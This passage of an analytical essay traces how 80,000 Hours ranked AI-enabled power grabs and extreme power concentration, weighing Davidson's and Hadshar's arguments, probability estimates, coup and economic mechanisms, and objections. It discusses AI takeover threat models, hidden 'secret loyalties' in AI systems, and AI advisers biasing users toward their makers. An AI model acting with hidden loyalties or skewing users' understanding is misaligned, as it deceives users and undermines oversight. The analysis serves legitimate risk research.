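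80,000 Hours was unsure how high to rank the new problem. It might be even more important for newcomers to consider than AI takeover, because so few people worked on it. Suppose that ten people worked on power grabs and 300, roughly Hilton's count for 2022, worked on AI takeover. Other things being equal, an extra person would then do as much good working on power grabs even if power grabs were only one-thirtieth as likely as AI takeover. The figure of ten is invented, but Davidson also found very little full-time work on the subject. He thinks earlier researchers neglected it because they expected AI takeover to be likelier and worse. On this view, an AI with alien values might leave nothing worthwhile, whereas a selfish human ruler might still build something good with the resources he didn't want for himself. Davidson thinks the comparison is less clear. He also understands the fear that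 talk of human power grabs will turn into accusations against particular people.

But neglect alone can't explain why the problem rose in 80,000 Hours' ranking, because stable totalitarianism was at least as neglected in 2024, when it ranked lower.

The opposite possibility was that power grabs would prove less pressing on closer study, or would add little danger if people dealt properly with the other problems on the list. Davidson's remarks to AXRP give this some support, since he thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing resources would help against both human and AI takeovers. But if people learned only how to make AI do what its controller wants, they would reduce the risk of AI takeover while giving an aspiring dictator the obedient workforce he needs. Davidson became more interested in human power grabs partly because he is fairly optimistic that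 researchers will solve that technical problem.

### How much the estimated danger changed

Neither Fenwick's profile nor the June announcement gives an overall probability, and 80,000 Hours didn't revise Clare's 0.3% estimate. It did have a reason to think the danger was nearer, because it now expected AGI sooner. But in Clare's calculation, earlier AGI most directly affects the first factor, the 25% chance that the necessary technology arrives within roughly a century. Raising that to 100% would only quadruple the result, to 1.25%. Any larger increase would require new views about how many people would try to seize power or how often they would succeed. Davidson's paper offers arguments for such views, but 80,000 Hours did not quantify them.

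The question changed more clearly. Clare asked whether a regime could entrench itself, while Fenwick mostly asks how somebody could seize power in the first place. If a dictator used AI to take over a country and fell ten years later, that would be an AI-enabled power grab but not stable totalitarianism. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most of his research was about seizing power and that consolidating it was a further stage. Fenwick argues that the future might come to depend on the whims of whoever won, but he doesn't estimate how long they would rule. By Ord's definition, a power grab is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of humanity's prospects, so evidence that coups will become easier supports only part of the case that power grabs are an existential risk.

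The new strategy also gave 80,000 Hours a reason to rewrite the entry regardless of the size of the risk. The organisation was already producing more profiles on the consequences of AGI, and it described the new list as part of that effort. The entry's higher place on the list is therefore weak evidence that 80,000 Hours thought lasting tyranny much more likely than it had the year before.

After the list had changed, AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson answered 10%, about the same as his estimate for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He thought some of the conditions were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligent AI. He suggested a 40% chance for each of two less likely steps, that somebody would decide to do something egregious and that it would work. The chance of both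 is 16%, so the other conditions would need a combined probability of about 60% for the total to be 10%. He wondered aloud whether the total should be higher, since either a company or the government might stage the coup.

His 10% estimate is for a coup in one country, however long the new regime lasts, while Clare's 0.3% is for entrenched rule anywhere in the world. The two estimates are compatible if about one in thirty such coups leads to entrenched rule and the risk from other countries is small.

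## The profile on extreme power concentration and its place in the ranking (late 2025 to 2026)

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who had co-written Fenwick's main source, rewrote his profile after about six months. 80,000 Hours dates the new version to October 2025. Hadshar had first written a profile on AI-enabled coups. In March 2026 she told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she changed the focus partly because talk of coups invites political arguments, and partly because she had come to care more about other ways a few people could gain control. The new profile is about a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, whether or not anyone seized power to do so.

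### From automation to political power

Hadshar first argues that if AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, money would move from workers to the owners of capital. She cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the researchers were asked instead about automating all occupations, the date was 2116, which suggests that neither date is very reliable. But she thinks AI could soon automate a large part of human labour even if the rest takes much longer.

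Automation would also let small groups do things that now take many helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. As in Davidson's argument about coups, a small group would not have to persuade an AI workforce to help. The people with the best systems would gain most, especially if automated research led to runaway progress in AI (an "intelligence explosion") at one company. Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast that another reason to expect a widening gap is that a billionaire who wants more work done today has to find, train and organise people, but could get more AI workers by paying for computing power.

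Economic advantage does not by itself put anyone in charge of a country, but Hadshar thinks it could become political control through power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, which weakens people's ability to see what is happening and act together.

Her account of power grabs mostly follows the earlier coup research, but she adds that somebody might hack an automated army. A coup might not take a large force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win if they persuade other forces not to intervene. Even a successful coup might leave its leaders far from controlling the future, because no government today makes all the important decisions.

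The economic argument is that governments need productive taxpayers, and would lose a selfish reason to look after everybody else if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar compared this with oil wealth. By her rough figures, oil provides 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI. But the reason may instead be that Norway depends less on oil. Other democracies might then not cope, since Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few oil states to tell which explanation is right.

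A company or country might also grow until it was much richer than the rest of the world combined. Hadshar thinks the conditions for this are demanding, since it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Walmart's revenue, the largest of any company, equals only about 0.6% of world output. But about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might eventually collect a similar share. She considers this route speculative, and also one in which the leader in AI claims the resources of outer space before anyone else can.

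Epistemic interference is the least studied of Hadshar's mechanisms, but it bears directly on Clare's estimate, which relied on people resisting. Hadshar suggests that people might not notice in time. Companies and governments could hide what their systems can do, events could move too fast to follow, and the AI advisers people relied on could favour the companies that built them. She told 80,000 Hours that even powerful people might be preoccupied with war or unemployment, or might accept a great deal of money to stand aside.

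Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, was doubtful and cited research co-written by Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many had feared. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly learn about the world through AI systems, and that judges and journalists are more important checks on power than the general public. She also accepted that AI might improve public understanding. Hadshar's argument makes resistance less certain than Clare assumed, but it doesn't show that it would fail.

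The mechanisms can reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government brings more wealth, and a confused public finds it harder to stop either. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and Apex holds three of the nine seats on the council that runs American AI development. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival. Economic models running on Apex's systems predict collapse and China pulling ahead, people's AI advisers defend the merger, and the proposal fails.

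On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar imagined how power could become concentrated without anyone abolishing elections. American parties would use biased AI systems to pick candidates the technology companies liked. The candidates would compete to offer the best handouts to voters without jobs, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

### The harms, with and without repression

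The most obvious harm is tyranny. Hadshar gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. She thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that well-meaning rulers might stop caring about everyone else once nobody could remove them.

The other harms Hadshar describes don't require repression. A kind ruler could make everybody rich and still leave them no say in their future. Fewer values and ways of life would survive, and the rulers might never question their own beliefs. She asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Victorians as permanent policy. These harms resemble Ord's idea of lost potential much more than the complete subservience in Clare's definition of totalitarianism.

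How much these losses matter depends on one's ethics. Someone who values political power only as protection against tyranny would have little to regret if a benevolent ruler could guarantee everyone's welfare forever. A ruler who cared about ethics might reflect on it more than a free society would, though from a narrower range of experience. Hadshar calls her specific arguments "more brittle" than the ordinary intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong, and she gives that intuition a fair amount of weight.

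She also expects such rule to be hard to reverse. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the workers' labour, and she repeats Clare's points about automated armies, succession and the absence of rivals. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them. But Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she is sceptical of claims that anything will last for ever, and that extreme power concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years or a hundred.

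### A top grade without a probability

80,000 Hours gives the problem its top grade, "highest priority", although Hadshar doesn't estimate how likely it is. She bases her case for its scale partly on the view that some of the mechanisms, such as AI replacing workers or one developer gaining a big lead, are "decently likely". She also argues that some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could equally help the people who control those systems. 80,000 Hours already ranks AI takeover first, so a danger with some of the same causes should rank high too.

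Even if the mechanisms are likely, that supports only the early steps of the argument. AI could replace most workers without leaving a few people in charge of everything, and Clare's calculation shows how quickly a chain of plausible steps can become improbable. The comparison with AI takeover is a better argument, but it holds only in part. More powerful AI would make both dangers worse, but an aspiring dictator also needs AI that obeys him. Hadshar acknowledges a similar point when she writes that fear of misaligned AI might discourage people from using it to seize power.

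Much of the case for working on the risk depends on how neglected it is. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on it, fewer of them full time, and of one public grant programme as of September 2025, worth $4 million. Later figures are no more exact. 80,000 Hours wrote on its list page in early 2026 that only a handful of people were working on AI-enabled power grabs. In its 2026 career guide, it estimated that about 1,000 people worked on AI alignment and control, and that for many other AI risks the number was "in the tens".

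If 30 people work on power concentration, about 33 times as many work on alignment and control. The 10% chance that 80,000 Hours once gave for an AI catastrophe is also about 33 times Clare's 0.3%. 80,000 Hours could therefore accept Clare's low figure and still rank the two problems close together, if both were equally bad and equally easy to make progress on. Hadshar says it is hard to judge how easy progress would be, because so few people have tried.

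She went further on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that power concentration is so much more neglected than extinction that it could be a hundredth as important and still be competitive. That ratio is about right if one compares the few dozen people working on power concentration with the few thousand whom 80,000 Hours (2026) counts as working to make advanced AI go well.

But the importance of power concentration depends on how long the damage lasts. If humanity survived for another 100 million years, a century of misrule followed by a full recovery would be one millionth of that time. If power concentration and extinction were equally likely, power concentration would have to make the long-term future 1% worse on average to be a hundredth as important as extinction. A 1% chance of permanently ruining the future would be enough. That is a modest requirement, but Hadshar's remark about ten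 or a hundred years doesn't show that power concentration meets it. She points out that AI takeover might not be permanent either, since an AI system could leave people alive and later change its goals.

### Objections and replies

Concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, a single dominant country would have no rival great power to fight, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and technical research could also reduce these risks, and that the struggle to become the sole power, which would come before any of the benefits, might make everyone more reckless. Like Davidson, she thinks some measures would help against both human and AI takeovers. She is unsure whether power concentration would increase or reduce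 other AI risks overall.

The same tension affects proposals for governing AI. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a single American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably be bad, and that an international project would be more representative but somebody would have to design its checks and balances from scratch. Caplan and Clare had similar worries about global institutions. Hadshar and MacAskill favour a body like Intelsat, which managed the global satellite network. The new body would govern AI but contract the work to several private companies. Hadshar concedes that this wouldn't keep power divided if an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead.

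Hadshar thinks extreme power concentration could turn out to be tolerable, but doesn't find the case for this very convincing. AI could make the powerless richer than today's billionaires, and rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to silence or torture their opponents. But rulers might still be spiteful or fanatical, and people would keep their wealth only as long as the rulers allowed.

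Power might also stay distributed, because automated AI research might not give anyone a lasting lead, and voters, legislatures and the media might defend the power they have. Hadshar agrees that extreme concentration is far from certain but considers it likely enough to be very concerning, which is hard to judge without a number. In a fuller answer for 80,000 Hours, she said slower progress would rule out some scenarios, such as a company secretly building a robot army, but a head of state could still buy personally loyal systems from several competing suppliers, and powerful people would have more time to distort what others know. She added that manual workers might become more valuable for a while if their jobs proved hard to automate, and could use that influence to strengthen institutions.

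Efforts to prevent power concentration could backfire. Publicity might give someone the idea, or start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to. Other measures might only change who wins. Government oversight, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even an audit for secret loyalties has this problem, because it could expose a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company had built to disable its systems if a government misused them. She recommends cautious language and work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules. This advice addresses the risk of giving people ideas better than it addresses the balance between companies and governments. On that balance, she could offer only a comparison to framing the US Constitution, where at some point one has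 to stop adding checks.

Efforts to prevent power concentration might also be futile, since a developer with vastly superior AI could do as it liked. Hadshar replies that nobody knows yet how strong the forces behind concentration will be, and that almost everyone, including most powerful people, has an interest in stopping it. But she weakened this reply in her interview with 80,000 Hours when she said that AI companies and the United States are already pursuing dominance, even though doing so may encourage their rivals to race.

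### Advice for a few readers

Although the problem has the top grade, Hadshar tells most people to keep the risk in mind for now and not to work on it directly. There are few jobs, she isn't confident enough in any intervention to direct many people towards it, and badly executed work could do harm. Yet 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good an extra person can do. If most extra people would achieve little or make things worse, the grade is misleading for them. It makes more sense for the few who are well placed to help, and Hadshar tells them that working on the problem is probably their best option.

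In 2022 Hilton graded stable totalitarianism only "sometimes recommended" because there were few openings. Hadshar reports much the same shortage, but it no longer lowers the grade. One difference is that she can name more concrete work. Besides the audits and wider access to AI that Fenwick had recommended, she suggests research on training AI systems to obey the law. Knowing about the risk may also help people at AI companies and in government avoid increasing it by accident.

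Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if she had to choose one area, it would be people's ability to understand events. She suggests building AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and giving courts, legislatures and investigative journalists access to the best models. This work could help against all the routes to concentrated power she describes, and against other AI risks. However, she found surprisingly little analysis of how the harm in this area would come about, so she recommends it more for its breadth than for any evidence that it works.

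### How other researchers responded

Hadshar warned readers not to take the profile as a consensus view. Her colleagues differ over whether they fear one ruler or a few thousand people with unchecked power, and over whether they worry most about the head of an AI company or a head of state. She told 80,000 Hours that Davidson gives power grabs more weight than she does, while other people find them too far-fetched to take seriously. Researchers on gradual disempowerment objected that it was arbitrary to separate rule by a few humans from rule by AI. She largely agreed, but said she keeps the distinction because it makes the subject easier to analyse.

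One reader, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thought the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover. The reader hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027 and invited people to apply for funding to change careers. This is weak independent support for the ranking, because 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving and Forethought, Hadshar's employer, among the sources of research and advice on which it bases its list.

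### The list in 2026

Extreme power concentration held second place throughout the year. In January, Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the numbered list, with extreme power concentration between power-seeking AI systems and engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in some ways. It adds that factory farming and global health would rank higher for someone who rejected its views on AGI, existential risk and future generations.

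In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours named extreme power concentration, power-seeking AI and AI-enabled biological risks as examples of the AI problems that it considers the world's most pressing "by a considerable margin". The site's menu listed the top three in the same order in July. By November, 80,000 Hours had renamed the first entry "Loss of control", with extreme power concentration still second. The organisation still considers it an open question which of the two dangers will come first, and devoted a podcast episode to it in September, with Davidson and Katja Grace as guests.

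The November menu doesn't include stable totalitarianism among its core problems or emerging priorities. Hadshar links to Clare's profile as further reading on how bad power concentration could be, but she doesn't use its 0.3% estimate.
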